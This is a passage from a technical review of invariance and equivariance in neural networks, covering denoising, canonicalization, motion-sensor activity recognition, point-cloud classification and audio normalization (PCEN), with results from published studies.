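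*Learning to reconstruct from saturated data* (2026) reports that a network with biases learned to rely partly on those constants to reconstruct a signal, and failed on the same signal at a tenth of the amplitude, a pure change of gain. Removing the biases improved the reconstruction.

The best-known experiment is on image denoising, or estimating a clean image x from a noisy one, x + σn, where σ is the noise level. In *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) trained four kinds of network, with and without biases, on various ranges of noise. When they trained on noise levels from 0 to 10, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255, and tested at 90, the network with biases performed poorly, but the bias-free version did about as well as the best available denoisers. All four architectures showed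 the same pattern, and removing the biases did not reduce performance within the training range.

Mohan and colleagues also examined why the ordinary networks failed. For any image, a ReLU network computes a matrix times the image, plus a constant. The constant was small at noise levels within the training range and grew sharply beyond it. They say this growth does not fully explain why bias-free networks generalize so well.

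The transfer guarantee cannot explain it either, because stronger noise is not a gain: it multiplies n but leaves x alone. A rearrangement that Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Towards Robust Image Denoising with Scale Equivariance*, use suggests a better explanation:

x + 90n = 9 · (x/9 + 10n)

A bias-free network therefore treats an image with noise level 90 like an image with a ninth of the contrast and noise level 10. It can do well if the training images contained enough faint detail. In *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*, Saied and Fleuret (2026) studied denoisers that are equivariant to changes of both contrast and brightness, and compared the difficulty of normalized image patches across noise levels. The middle 95% of difficulties at noise level 10 included 88% of the patches at level 50, but the middle 95% at level 50 included only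 19% of the patches at level 10. Accordingly, their denoisers generalized better to stronger noise than to weaker noise. Gain equivariance helps here because it turns an unfamiliar noise level into a change in contrast that the training data partly cover.

Later results support the original finding. Zhang and Guo trained a simple gain-equivariant network on one kind of noise and tested it on three others. It beat eight more elaborate denoisers on all three and came within 0.14 decibels of the best on the training noise. Since the architectures differed in many ways, equivariance may not account for the whole advantage. Markou (2026), in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, trained a small bias-free network on noise levels up to 64. At level 200 it still raised image quality from 7.4 to 20.0 decibels, although Markou did not train a version with biases for comparison.

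### Canonicalization and frame averaging

Saied and Fleuret obtain equivariance without changing the network at all. Let m be the average pixel value of an image y, s the standard deviation of its pixel values and p any network. Their denoiser is

f(y) = s · p((y − m)/s) + m

Multiplying the image by a and adding b changes m to am + b and multiplies s by a, so p receives the same input and the last step restores the new contrast and brightness. Saied and Fleuret prove that every function equivariant to such changes has this form, so the method excludes none of them. The method is canonicalization with the transformation reapplied at the end. *The Equalizer* (2026) applies a similar idea to neural audio codecs, networks that compress sound. Doubling the amplitude of the input lowered a standard codec's speech-quality score from 2.61 to 2.45, but hardly changed the score of a version that handled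 the gain separately.

Rotation requires a function c(x) that estimates the input's orientation. The network then computes p(c(x)⁻¹·x), and if the output should turn with the input, c(x) rotates it back. *CP$^2$* (2025) gives the condition for this to work, which is that c itself must be equivariant: c(g·x) = g·c(x). Then

c(g·x)⁻¹ · g·x = c(x)⁻¹ · g⁻¹ · g·x = c(x)⁻¹ · x

and p again receives the same input. The estimate does not have to be accurate. *Equivariant Transformer Networks* (2019) points out that the invariance holds for any values of the estimator's parameters, so a consistent error merely leads to a different standard orientation.

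Principal-axis alignment is a hand-designed c. Kaba and colleagues instead learned c together with p, as *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) describes. That paper also shows how to build c from an ordinary network when the group is finite. This c runs every rotated copy of the input through the network, compares each output with a fixed reference vector, and picks the rotation whose output matches best.

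The standard orientation that c learns may not suit p. In *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models* (2023), a pretrained network with learned canonicalization scored 93.29% on CIFAR-10 photographs and 92.96% on rotated ones. With augmentation over all angles instead, it scored 94.91% and 90.11%, and with augmentation up to 10 degrees, 96.97% and 57.77%. Canonicalization gave the best result on rotated photographs and the worst on the originals. During training, c keeps changing, so p receives photographs in many orientations, as it would with augmentation. To remedy this, *CP$^2$* adds a training term that encourages c to choose the orientation most common in the data.

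Another weakness is that the chosen orientation can jump when the input changes slightly, for example when two principal axes are nearly tied. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) notes that Kaba and colleagues' method does not guarantee continuity, and proposes an alternative that does.

Frame averaging reduces this problem by using several standard orientations. It averages p(h⁻¹·x) over every h in a small set F(x), called a frame, that rotates with the input. With principal axes, four choices of sign give a right-handed set of axes. Averaging over all four removes the need for a sign convention and takes four runs of p per input, instead of one for each of many sampled rotations. The output can still jump if two axes are equally strong and swap places.

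### What equivariant layers cost

Group convolutions need more arithmetic than ordinary ones. Cohen and Welling halved the number of filters to keep the number of parameters about the same. With four orientations per filter, each layer then has twice as many input and output maps as an ordinary layer, so it does about four times the arithmetic. A designer could instead use that computation for a larger ordinary network. The amount of arithmetic rises with the number of orientations, and Cohen and Welling acknowledge that listing every transformation may be infeasible for a large group. Equivariant layers for continuous rotations don't need such a list, but Karella and colleagues measured them as up to 14 times slower than their own invariant layers.

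Equivariance also rules out many standard components. Layer normalization, which most transformers use, rescales features to a fixed size, erasing the gain. Markou found that a single such layer destroyed a bias-free network's equivariance. Before Saied and Fleuret's method, denoisers equivariant to both contrast and brightness needed special layers throughout, which ruled out standard attention and made the network 1.6 to 1.7 times slower. *Normalization-equivariant Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that these denoisers couldn't use ReLU either. Saied and Fleuret's method avoids these restrictions and added no measurable running time on a graphics processor.

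The designer must know the group whatever the architecture, as Yang and colleagues' results for quarter turns and tilted photographs showed. Mohan and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained networks to remove blur and noise together. The bias-free networks generalized to new noise levels when the amount of blur was fixed, but they did no better than ordinary networks on new amounts of blur.

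## Does the test-time shift stay within the built-in or sampled transformations?

The transfer guarantee for built-in invariance applies only when the test-time shift consists of transformations in the group the designer chose. Augmentation has a similar limit, because training provides direct evidence only about the transformations the designer sampled. Either kind of classifier may still do well outside these limits, but no theorem guarantees it.

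### Sensors strapped on one at a time

Baek and colleagues designed TRI-HAR for people who exercise or do rehabilitation at home and strap on several motion sensors before each session. Each sensor may end up at a different angle. To imitate this, Baek and colleagues rotated each sensor's test readings separately. They compared TRI-HAR, trained without rotated data, with five conventional networks, each trained once on the original recordings and once with augmentation. The augmentation drew a new random rotation for every sensor in every training window, so it covered the whole rotation group.

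The table gives macro-F1 in percent on people not in the training data. TinyHAR is one of the five conventional networks, and "best augmented" is the highest score any of them reached after augmentation.

| Dataset | Sensors | TinyHAR, as recorded | TinyHAR, rotated | TinyHAR, augmented, rotated | Best augmented, rotated | TRI-HAR, as recorded or rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAMAP2 | 3 | 82.10 | 31.64 | 79.99 | 79.99 | 83.64 |
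| DSADS | 5 | 82.82 | 26.60 | 82.50 | 86.11 | 89.07 |
| Opportunity | 7 | 38.13 | 7.37 | 29.98 | 33.56 | 38.06 |
| RealDISP | 9 | 88.13 | 52.43 | 88.36 | 88.38 | 91.94 |

Augmentation recovered most of the lost performance, but TRI-HAR still led by about 3 to 4.5 points on rotated data. Some of this lead probably has nothing to do with rotation, because TRI-HAR seems to be a better network overall on DSADS and RealDISP. It also beat the best conventional network on the original recordings of those datasets, by 5.8 and 3.5 points. With augmentation, the best conventional network scored 86.11 on rotated DSADS data, higher than the 83.23 that the best one without augmentation scored on the original recordings. On RealDISP, the two corresponding scores were almost the same.

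On the other two datasets, even with augmentation, the best conventional score was lower on the rotated recordings than on the original ones, by about 2 points on PAMAP2 and 8 on Opportunity. The number of sensors doesn't explain the difference, since RealDISP has the most. Opportunity has only four subjects and one-second windows, which may have made the invariance harder to learn, but Baek and colleagues did not investigate this. They also don't report how the augmented networks scored on the original recordings, so it is unclear whether augmentation lowers scores in ordinary use.

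On the Opportunity dataset with the sensors as recorded, the conventional network MLP-HAR beat TRI-HAR by about 4 points. TRI-HAR is the better choice for a designer who expects arbitrary sensor orientations, but MLP-HAR is better if the designer can rely on people to attach the sensors as they did in that dataset.

Building in the wrong group can hurt robustness, as Baek and colleagues' joint-rotation variant shows. It is invariant only to rotations that all the sensors share, and it lost 17 to 51 points when each sensor turned separately. On RealDISP, its score fell to 36.6, below those of all five conventional networks without augmentation (39.7 to 53.4). Tests with only shared rotations would not have revealed this weakness, because the variant's scores didn't change at all under them.

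The rotations so far were all artificial, but RealDISP also contains a physical displacement. In one set of recordings, an instructor deliberately moved and turned the sensors. Baek and colleagues excluded all of these recordings from training. TRI-HAR scored 85.3 on them, compared with 78.5 for the best augmented network, TinyHAR, and 77.6 for the best network without augmentation, MLP-HAR. TRI-HAR's lead over MLP-HAR was 7.7 points here but averaged about 2.4 points on the other four groups of recordings. Augmentation raised the scores of four conventional networks by 1.4 to 6.9 points and lowered MLP-HAR's by 2.9.

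This comparison is the study's best evidence that built-in invariance helps with a shift that nobody simulated. The evidence is limited because it comes from a single group of recordings and the instructor changed the sensors' positions as well as their angles. A sensor moved along the arm records a different motion, which no rotation can undo. This may be why TRI-HAR scored about 8 points lower on the displaced sensors than on the other groups.

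TRI-HAR is also much slower than MLP-HAR. On a desktop processor, it labeled 99% of windows within 68 milliseconds for three sensors and 86 milliseconds for five, while MLP-HAR took just over one millisecond. A new window arrives only about every 2.5 seconds, so a computer that receives the sensor data can easily keep up. Baek and colleagues did not run TRI-HAR on a wearable device. Much of its running time is spent applying the equivariant layers separately to each sensor, which also makes the network invariant to separate rotations of the sensors.

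Baek and colleagues did not test hand-designed orientation-invariant features, the most important comparison for feature design. They list these features and explicit calibration as future work. One could, for example, compute Kobayashi and colleagues' feature for each sensor and train an ordinary network on the results. This approach would also be invariant to separate rotations and probably much faster, but its accuracy on these four datasets is unknown.

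### Orientations missing from training

Baek and colleagues' augmentation covered every rotation the test could contain. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, studied what happens when training covers fewer rotations. In one experiment, Wang trained networks to predict how an object, represented as a cloud of points, would move after a given action. The training objects were turned by 0 to 90 degrees about one axis, while the test objects were in all orientations.

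The table gives the squared prediction error divided by the squared size of the actual change. A network that always predicts no change scores 1.

| Training examples | Equivariant, any orientation | Ordinary, training orientations | Ordinary, all orientations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.939 | 0.900 | 2.03 |
| 128 | 0.647 | 0.327 | 1.66 |
| 512 | 0.433 | 0.217 | 3.15 |

The ordinary network was clearly better within the training orientations, with half the equivariant network's error at 512 examples, but it was worse than predicting no change across all orientations. More examples from the same narrow range didn't fix this. When Wang trained the ordinary network for longer, its error across all orientations fell to about 0.6 at 2,048 examples but rose to 0.96 at 8,192, as the network fitted the training orientations more closely.

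Wider coverage helped far more than more data. Without augmentation, the ordinary networks' error was typically 13 to 17 times as large in the worst unfamiliar orientation as in the familiar ones. When Wang augmented the data with rotations from the whole group, the ratio fell to between 1.06 and 1.46, compared with 1.00 for the equivariant network. When a planning program used the networks to steer simulated objects, the ratio was 1.071 with augmentation and 1.000 with equivariance.

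A network with a ratio near 1 has similar error in familiar and unfamiliar orientations, but that error can still be high. If an ordinary network has half the equivariant network's error in familiar orientations, then even with a ratio of 1.46, its error in unfamiliar orientations is 73% of the equivariant network's. Wang makes a similar point about the equivariant network, whose error of 0.433 was uniform but moderate.

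These experiments are very small. The equivariant network had 16,856 parameters and the ordinary one 124,512, most of the data was simulated, and Wang ran everything on a laptop. The results support the general claim that coverage matters more than the amount of data from a narrow range, but the exact ratios may not carry over to larger networks or other tasks.

### Objects turned in any direction

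Researchers have tested coverage most often on ModelNet40, a set of computer-designed objects. Litany and colleagues used it for Vector Neurons, networks whose features are vectors that rotate with the object. *Equivariant Sheaf Neural Networks* (2026) describes the standard protocol, which has three conditions. The first uses rotations about the vertical axis in both training and testing. The second trains on vertical-axis rotations but tests on all rotations, which measures how well a network handles orientations outside its coverage. The third uses all rotations in both training and testing, which measures how well augmentation works when its coverage is complete.

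Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected results for many networks and added those for their own network, DiPVNet, in *Hierarchical Direction Perception via Atomic Dot-Product Operators for Rotation-Invariant Point Clouds Learning*. The results include ScanObjectNN, a set of scans of real objects. The table shows accuracy in percent when the test objects could have any orientation. DGCNN is an ordinary network, VN-DGCNN is its Vector Neuron version, and Pose Selector builds on alignment to principal axes.

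| Network | ModelNet40, vertical in training | ModelNet40, any rotation in training | Real scans, vertical in training | Real scans, any rotation in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGCNN | 20.6 | 81.1 | 17.7 | 71.8 |
| VN-DGCNN | 89.5 | 90.2 | 83.5 | 84.2 |
| Pose Selector | 90.2 | 90.2 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| DiPVNet | 91.4 | 91.4 | 87.5 | 87.4 |

The ordinary network fails almost completely on transformations its training did not cover. The gap that remains after full augmentation is less certain. Hu and colleagues report 81.1% for the augmented DGCNN, but Litany and colleagues report 88.6%, which is 1.6 points below the Vector Neuron version. Both figures are nominally for the same network and test, so advocates of built-in invariance and of augmentation could each cite one in support.

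DiPVNet combines two of the three routes. It starts from VN-DGCNN and adds features computed from inner products between each point's vectors and those of its neighbors, along with a power spectrum averaged over directions. The inner products alone raised ModelNet40 accuracy from 89.5% to 90.6%, while the power spectrum alone made no difference. The full network, which merges both with an attention mechanism, reached 91.4%. Hand-designed invariants can therefore still help a network that is already equivariant.

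The newest comparison, *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui, 2026), includes all three routes. Chowdhury and colleagues trained ten networks on ten ModelNet40 classes, all with a consistency penalty that compared each object with rotated, noisy and partly hidden copies. Three of the networks (RIConv, RIConv++ and RISurConv) compute hand-designed invariant features from each point's neighborhood, two use Vector Neurons, and five are ordinary. The researchers retrained the five ordinary networks with labeled training copies rotated by up to 270 degrees in either direction about each of three axes. They then rotated 300 test objects through a full circle about four axes, in steps of 10 degrees.

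RIConv++ did best, with accuracy between 90.7% and 94.7% at every angle. The table shows how much less accurate the equivariant and augmented networks were on average.

| Network | Route | Average gap to RIConv++, in points |
|---|---|---|
| PointMLP | Augmentation | 3.7 |
| VN-PointNet | Vector Neurons | 5.4 |
| DGCNN | Augmentation | 7.6 |
| PointTransformer | Augmentation | 8.0 |
| VN-DGCNN | Vector Neurons | 8.4 |
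| PointNet | Augmentation | 9.1 |
| PointNet++ | Augmentation | 10.4 |

How these networks obtain their invariance does not fully determine their ranking, so a designer choosing among them would have to consider other factors too. The best network trained with augmentation beat both Vector Neuron networks. RISurConv, which uses hand-designed features, scored only 69.3% to 77.7% because its training went wrong, though its accuracy also varied little with angle.

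The gaps are also nearly the same at every angle. PointNet++ was 10.3 points behind with unrotated objects, and its gap stayed between 6.7 and 13.3 points throughout. Training on rotations in steps of 30 degrees across the full range was enough for the network to handle the angles in between. The training rotations varied randomly by up to 8 degrees around each step, so the network never trained on angles more than 8 degrees from a step. Its average gap for turns about the vertical axis was 10.1 points at those untrained angles and 10.3 at the trained ones.

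The labeled data did have to include the full range of rotations. Before the retraining, labeled objects were turned by no more than about 90 degrees about the vertical axis and less about the others, although the consistency penalty already used rotations from all of SO(3). DGCNN's accuracy then fell from 93.7% on unrotated objects to 69.7% on objects turned by 120 degrees. Wider augmentation removed the dependence on angle but lowered DGCNN's accuracy on unrotated objects from 95.0% to 84.7%. In contrast, Caramaschi and colleagues found that augmentation for tilted patient monitors did not measurably reduce performance on the original signals.

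These results are not directly comparable with those from the standard protocol, because Chowdhury and colleagues used a quarter of the classes and left out objects such as bottles and vases, which look the same when turned about their axis. Their training budget was also modest, so the ordinary networks might catch up with longer training.

### Noise and missing surfaces

Rotation invariance does not protect a network against noise, and the way the network obtains it can make noise more harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues shifted each point by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 5% of the object's radius in each direction. Without the consistency penalty, accuracy fell from about 93% to 29% for RIConv++ and from 91% to 44% for RIConv, but only from 94% to 85% for DGCNN. The hand-designed features in RIConv and RIConv++ measure angles and distances relative to local axes, which the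 network computes from nearby points. Noise rotates those axes, which changes every feature that depends on them. Noise can also greatly reduce the accuracy of ordinary networks, as it did for PointNet++, which fell from 89% to 48%.

Training with noisy copies and the consistency penalty raised RIConv++'s accuracy under noise by 52.7 points, to 83%, while its accuracy on rotated objects hardly changed. This supports combining built-in invariance with augmentation, since the features can handle the rotations, which the designer can describe exactly, and augmentation can handle the noise.

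Augmentation for one kind of damage rarely helps with another. Chowdhury and colleagues tested their networks on ModelNet40-C, a separate collection of 15 kinds of corruption. Training on the copies with hidden surfaces raised average accuracy by 10.5 points on occluded objects and by 13.4 on simulated laser scans, which also lack parts of the surface. Accuracy on objects with stray background points was 29.9% before this training and fell by 1.4 points after it, because none of the copies had stray points. RIConv++, which is built to be rotation-invariant, tied with the ordinary network PointMLP for the best average over all corruptions, at 82.3%. Built-in rotation invariance therefore gave no overall advantage on shifts outside the rotation group.

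### Gain, noise and reverberation

The same distinction matters for sound, where engineers often describe a gain-invariant feature as robust to noise in general. An example with PCEN, which divides the energy in each frequency band by a running average of that band's recent energy, shows the difference. Suppose insects produce an energy of 1 in some band and a bird call adds 4. When the call begins, the running average is still about 1, so the quotient jumps from 1 to 5. (This ignores PCEN's other parameters.)

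| | Background | Background plus call | Quotient before and during the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 1 | 5 | 1, then 5 |
| Microphone gain raises all energies tenfold | 10 | 50 | 1, then 5 |
| Insects are ten times louder | 10 | 14 | 1, then 1.4 |

PCEN cancels the gain completely. It also maps the louder insects to the same background level of 1, which keeps a classifier from mistaking steady noise for a signal. But it can't make the call stand out as much as before, because the call is quieter relative to the insects in the recording itself.

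Reverberation generally changes a gain-invariant feature, because its effect is usually more than a gain. Suppose an echo returns a quarter of a sound's energy one time step later. A click with energies of 4 and then 0 becomes 4 and then 1, and no gain turns 0 into 1. But if the echoes are much shorter than a time step, they act roughly like a fixed gain in each band, which PCEN can remove.

Field recordings of migrating birds contain several of these changes at once. In *Robust sound event detection in bioacoustic sensor networks*, Lostanlen, Salamon and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect the short calls that birds make in flight at night. They used one night of recordings from six sites near Ithaca, New York, each time training on three sites, tuning the settings on two and testing on the sixth. All six recorders had the same hardware, so the shift came mostly from the surroundings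 rather than microphone gain.

When Lostanlen and colleagues replaced PCEN with a log-mel spectrogram in their best system, it missed about 60% more calls on average, and more than twice as many at two of the six sites. PCEN helped most in the first half of the night. Insect noise fell by about 10 decibels between 8 p.m. and midnight, and the original network, which used log-mel features, missed most calls until late in the night. At some sites, the PCEN network detected over 70% of calls from 10 p.m. onward, a level the original network reached only at 2 a.m.

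However, PCEN did not remove the differences between sites. Around 2 a.m., the PCEN network found about 60% of warbler and sparrow calls at a typical site but only 30% at one of the others. To reduce this variation, Lostanlen and colleagues added a small network that adjusts the detection threshold to the background noise of the past half hour. This made results more consistent across sites when combined with PCEN, but brought no improvement with log-mel features.

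Augmentation also worked better with PCEN. When Lostanlen and colleagues trained on copies of the recordings with altered pitch or speed, accuracy improved at all six sites with PCEN but at only four with log-mel features. They attribute this to the fact that altering the pitch of a recording also alters the insect sounds in it, which produces a background that doesn't occur in nature. PCEN flattens the background, so the alteration mainly affects the call. If this is right, invariant features can extend the range of conditions in which augmentation helps. Removing PCEN from the final system did more harm than removing the augmentation.

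Buyuksolak, Gok and Okman (2026) give weaker evidence from speech in *EdgeSpot*. They trained small networks on one collection of recordings to recognize spoken keywords from a few examples, then tested them on another collection. They report that adding only PCEN improved results on the new collection but give no figures for this comparison. The complete system raised accuracy there from 73.7% to 82.0%, with 1% false alarms and ten examples per keyword. On the training collection, the detection rate rose only from 95.5% to 95.7%, though there was little room for improvement.

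The larger gain on new recordings may not come from PCEN alone, because the system also added an attention mechanism and changed some of the early layers. Nor was the gain larger on new recordings in every version of the network. In the smallest version, it was 4.5 points on both collections. Buyuksolak and colleagues attribute PCEN's benefit to how it evens out the statistics of the spectrogram, a broader effect than gain invariance.

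A gain can also fall outside PCEN's group by changing too quickly, even though a constant gain is inside it. After a change, the running average still contains energy from before, so the quotient is wrong until the average catches up. *Adaptive Per-Channel Energy Normalization Front-end for Robust Audio Signal Processing* included among its tests recordings with a new random gain, between −8 and +8 decibels, every 250 milliseconds. Its fixed version of PCEN had a memory of about the same length (25 steps of 10 milliseconds). If the gain rises by 8 decibels, the energy grows by a factor of 6.3, and at first the quotient grows by nearly as much.

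The adaptive version uses a small network to set PCEN's parameters at every time step. On a test with 50 classes of everyday sounds, it scored 61.25% on clean audio and 55.75% on altered audio, compared with 55.75% and 40.00% for the fixed version. Learning the parameters in training and then keeping them fixed did not help on altered audio (38.50%).

This experiment doesn't isolate gain either. Some of the altered recordings had babble, some had background music and some had gain jumps, and the scores combine all three. Each network was also trained and tested on the same kind of audio, so there was no distribution shift. The adaptive version may simply be a more capable network, since it was better on clean audio too. The results do show that training on altered audio was not enough to make fixed PCEN work well on it.

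### How to test a particular application

An engineer can measure directly whether a shift stays inside the group by recording the same event twice. For motion sensors, this means strapping two units to the same spot, one as in the training data and one as a user might attach it. Let x be the recording from the first unit and x′ the recording from the second. The quantity

min over g of ‖x′ − g·x‖ / ‖x′‖

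is the fraction of the new recording that the best gain, rotation and delay fail to explain. If it is close to zero, the transfer guarantee applies almost exactly. For sound, the engineer can place one microphone near the speaker and another across the room. Gain will explain part of the difference, and noise and reverberation will account for much of the rest.

The next step is to train an ordinary network, the same network with augmentation, a classifier with hand-designed invariant features and, if possible, an equivariant network, tuning each with equal effort. The engineer should fix the augmentation range before seeing any test data, because otherwise it will match the test better than real use. The engineer should then test each classifier separately on original recordings, artificially transformed copies of them, and recordings from real use with new people, devices or places.

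The drop in accuracy from the originals to their transformed copies measures how much invariance the model lacks. A further drop on recordings from real use points to changes outside the transformation group. Baek and colleagues had all three kinds of test data but did not test hand-designed features. Chowdhury and colleagues did test such features, but on objects they had rotated artificially.

If accuracy is still low in real use, the engineer can estimate the transformation and undo it before classifying. When Tang did this for motion sensors that people had put back on without guidance, most of the errors disappeared, so rotation had probably caused them. Building in rotation invariance would therefore have been sensible. If undoing the transformation helps little, it would be better to collect recordings from more people and places, or to augment with the noise and echoes found in real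 use.

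## Does invariance remove information the task needs?

The second premise of the transfer guarantee is that the label doesn't depend on what the invariance removes. This premise fails when a classifier needs the direction of gravity to distinguish sitting from lying. Rotation-invariant features protect the classifier against a badly mounted sensor, but they also remove the direction of gravity, so it can't distinguish the two postures.

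Enforcing invariance can reduce accuracy even when the label is invariant. In photographs, baseballs point in every direction, but coffee mugs mostly stand upright. Rotating a picture of a mug does not change its label, yet an upright position is still some evidence for "mug", and a rotation-invariant classifier cannot use it. Lawrence and colleagues use the term "distributional symmetry breaking" for data in which the versions of an input within one orbit are not equally likely.

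The digits 6 and 9 are a borderline case. Lawrence and colleagues treat an upside-down 6 and a 9 as different shapes that look similar, since networks can learn to tell the two digits apart with high accuracy. On this view, the label is invariant to rotation, and ignoring orientation makes the task harder but not impossible.

How much orientation helps depends on how reliable it is in use. Suppose that sitting and lying are equally common, that the invariant features can't separate them at all, and that wearers mount the sensor either correctly or a quarter turn out, which makes each posture look like the other. An invariant classifier is then right half the time. A classifier that uses the direction of gravity is right whenever the sensor is mounted correctly, so it does better if more than half of the wearers mount it correctly. If instead every orientation is equally likely, a reading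 that consists only of gravity contains no information about posture, so invariance removes nothing useful.

### Five activity datasets

Yurtman and Barshan (2017) measured this loss on five public activity datasets. They divided the recordings into windows of a few seconds and computed statistics of each signal, such as its mean, variance and strongest frequencies. They reduced these statistics to 30 numbers and trained four classifiers on them: a Gaussian model of each activity, a nearest-neighbor classifier, a support vector machine and a small neural network. They tested each classifier on randomly chosen windows and on people absent from the training data.

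Averaged over all these combinations, accuracy was 21.2 percentage points lower with random sensor orientations than with fixed ones. This drop shrank to 15.5 points with the nine hand-designed invariants, which include the length of the readings, to 13.5 with the lengths alone, and to 7.6 when each window was aligned to its principal axes. The table gives accuracy in percent on new people, averaged over the four classifiers.

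| Dataset | Fixed orientation | Random orientation | Lengths | Nine invariants | Principal axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 19 activities, five sensor units | 86.1 | 57.1 | 67.9 | 74.5 | 78.2 |
| B: 5 activities, four accelerometers | 85.0 | 63.4 | 83.0 | 81.0 | 77.4 |
| C: 6 activities, phone at the waist | 90.4 | 57.1 | 71.0 | 59.5 | 68.1 |
| D: 12 activities, one unit on the hip | 73.6 | 54.5 | 42.3 | 46.0 | 66.4 |
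| E: 7 activities, one accelerometer on the chest | 44.4 | 46.1 | 42.7 | 50.9 | 47.7 |

For the "random orientation" column, Yurtman and Barshan rotated every window separately in both the training and test data, so the column does not measure a distribution shift. The classifiers could learn from rotated examples, much as they would with augmentation over all rotations, except that each window appears only once. Principal-axis alignment scored almost 14 points higher on average. More rotated copies per window might have narrowed this gap, but they did not test that.

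Even the best invariant method, principal axes, lost 22 points on dataset C, where sitting, standing and lying make up half of the activities. It lost 8 points on dataset A, which has many more kinds of movement and five sensor units. Dataset E is an exception because the classifiers did poorly on new people even with the sensor in its usual position. Yurtman and Barshan conclude that one accelerometer on the chest doesn't provide enough information to recognize activities such as talking while standing.

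The accuracies that Yurtman and Barshan report imply that the average loss grew with the number of invariants, from 13.5 points with the length alone to 15.0 with the first three, 15.3 with the first six and 15.5 with all nine. Noise is part of the reason, because each difference between successive readings combines the noise of both, and the last invariants measure angles between axes that themselves come from differences of differences. The classifiers also received only 30 numbers however many features went in, so noisy features may have displaced useful ones.

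Each of the nine invariants also spans at most four consecutive readings, which is between 0.03 and 0.375 seconds depending on the dataset. They therefore don't describe how the direction of a movement at one moment relates to its direction half a second later. Principal-axis alignment keeps these relations because it rotates the whole window at once. Adding more invariants can't restore information about posture, because rotation-invariant features exclude it by definition.

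### What an Earth frame recovers

Yurtman, Barshan and Fidan (2018) later tried to keep more of the signal by estimating each sensor's orientation relative to the Earth, in *Activity Recognition Invariant to Wearable Sensor Unit Orientation Using Differential Rotational Transformations*. The accelerometer gives the direction of gravity over longer periods, the magnetometer gives magnetic north, and the gyroscope measures how the sensor turns from moment to moment. Combining these measurements gives a rotation Rₙ that converts reading n from the sensor's axes to axes fixed to the Earth.

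Expressing the readings along the Earth's axes makes them independent of how the sensor sits on the body. It also removes the posture, because gravity points down in these axes whether the wearer sits or lies. To recover information about movement, Yurtman and colleagues added the sensor's rotation between successive readings:

Dₙ = Rₙ₊₁ · Rₙ⁻¹

If the wearer mounts the sensor differently, every Rₙ becomes RₙP for some fixed rotation P, and

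Rₙ₊₁P · (RₙP)⁻¹ = Rₙ₊₁ · P · P⁻¹ · Rₙ⁻¹ = Dₙ

Dₙ is therefore invariant too. It describes how the body part turns, provided that the sensor doesn't slip during the window.

They tested the method on dataset A with seven classifiers, always on people who were not in the training data. Accuracy over all 19 activities was 87.2% with fixed sensors and 82.5% with the new method, a loss of 4.7 points. The loss was 8.4 points with principal axes, 12.5 with the Earth frame without the added rotations, and 18.8 with lengths. The table separates the four activities in which people stayed still from the other 15. As in 2017, they applied random orientations to both the training and test data.

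| | Fixed orientation | Random orientation | Earlier invariant methods | Earth frame with added rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting, standing and two ways of lying | 81.2 | 42.6 | 31.7 to 62.2 | 66.8 |
| Other activities | 88.8 | 58.8 | 78.2 to 83.2 | 86.7 |

Invariance barely reduces accuracy for the moving activities. For the four still ones, the new method recovers about 24 of the 39 points lost to random orientation, but accuracy remains 14 points below that of fixed sensors. These four activities account for almost two thirds of the method's overall loss in accuracy. For example, the support vector machine recognized 286 of 480 windows of sitting, but classified 97 as standing still in an elevator and 81 as lying on the back. Yurtman and colleagues don't identify what still distinguishes the postures when the classifier gets them right, but it may be small movements such as breathing.

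### A test for preferred orientations

With motion sensors, the designer can guess that posture matters. In other datasets the preferred orientations are harder to notice, because someone may have aligned the data years ago without saying so. Lawrence and colleagues devised a test that splits the dataset in half, applies a random transformation from the group to every input in one half, and trains a small network to tell the halves apart. The network's accuracy on held-out inputs is about 50% if all orientations are equally likely, because random rotations then leave the distribution unchanged, and approaches 100% if every object faces the same way.

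For a finite group the best possible score has a formula. If an object has r versions and version i makes up a share θᵢ of the data, the score is

1 − ½ · Σ min(1/r, θᵢ)

Suppose 70% of the mugs in a collection are upright and 10% are in each of the other three quarter-turn positions. The score is then 1 − ½ · (0.25 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 72.5%. If all the mugs are upright, the score is 87.5% rather than 100%, because a quarter of the randomly turned pictures are upright too. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the measured score was 86.9%, so the digits are almost perfectly aligned.

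Two widely used three-dimensional datasets are also highly aligned. ModelNet40, the collection of computer-designed objects, scored 93.9%. QM9, a collection of 133,000 small molecules with computed properties, scored 98.3%, although molecules have no natural orientation. Lawrence and colleagues trace this alignment to the software that generated the molecules' shapes. They found a similar bias in crystal structures written as text for a language model. The order of the atoms has no physical meaning, but a classifier could tell the original order from a shuffled one 95% of the time. Earlier researchers had noticed that shuffling the atoms made the language model worse.

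Lawrence and colleagues then measured how much invariance reduced accuracy on the aligned data. The table gives accuracy in percent, with quarter turns for the digits and all rotations for the objects.

| Training | Test | MNIST | ModelNet40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, original data | Original | 98.8 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary network, augmented | Original | 97.6 | 62.0 |
| Equivariant network | Original or rotated | 98.0 | 60.1 |
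| Ordinary network, original data | Rotated | 40.7 | 16.9 |
| Ordinary network, augmented | Rotated | 97.6 | 62.4 |

On ModelNet40, augmentation lowered accuracy by 16 points on the original objects and raised it by more than 45 points on rotated ones. It therefore improves overall accuracy if more than about 26% of the objects in use arrive in a random orientation. For the digits, the threshold is only about 2%. These numbers depend on the network, and Lawrence and colleagues did not aim for the highest possible accuracy. Litany and colleagues found a much smaller loss for DGCNN, but their objects were already turned about the vertical axis, which removes part of the orientation cue for every network.

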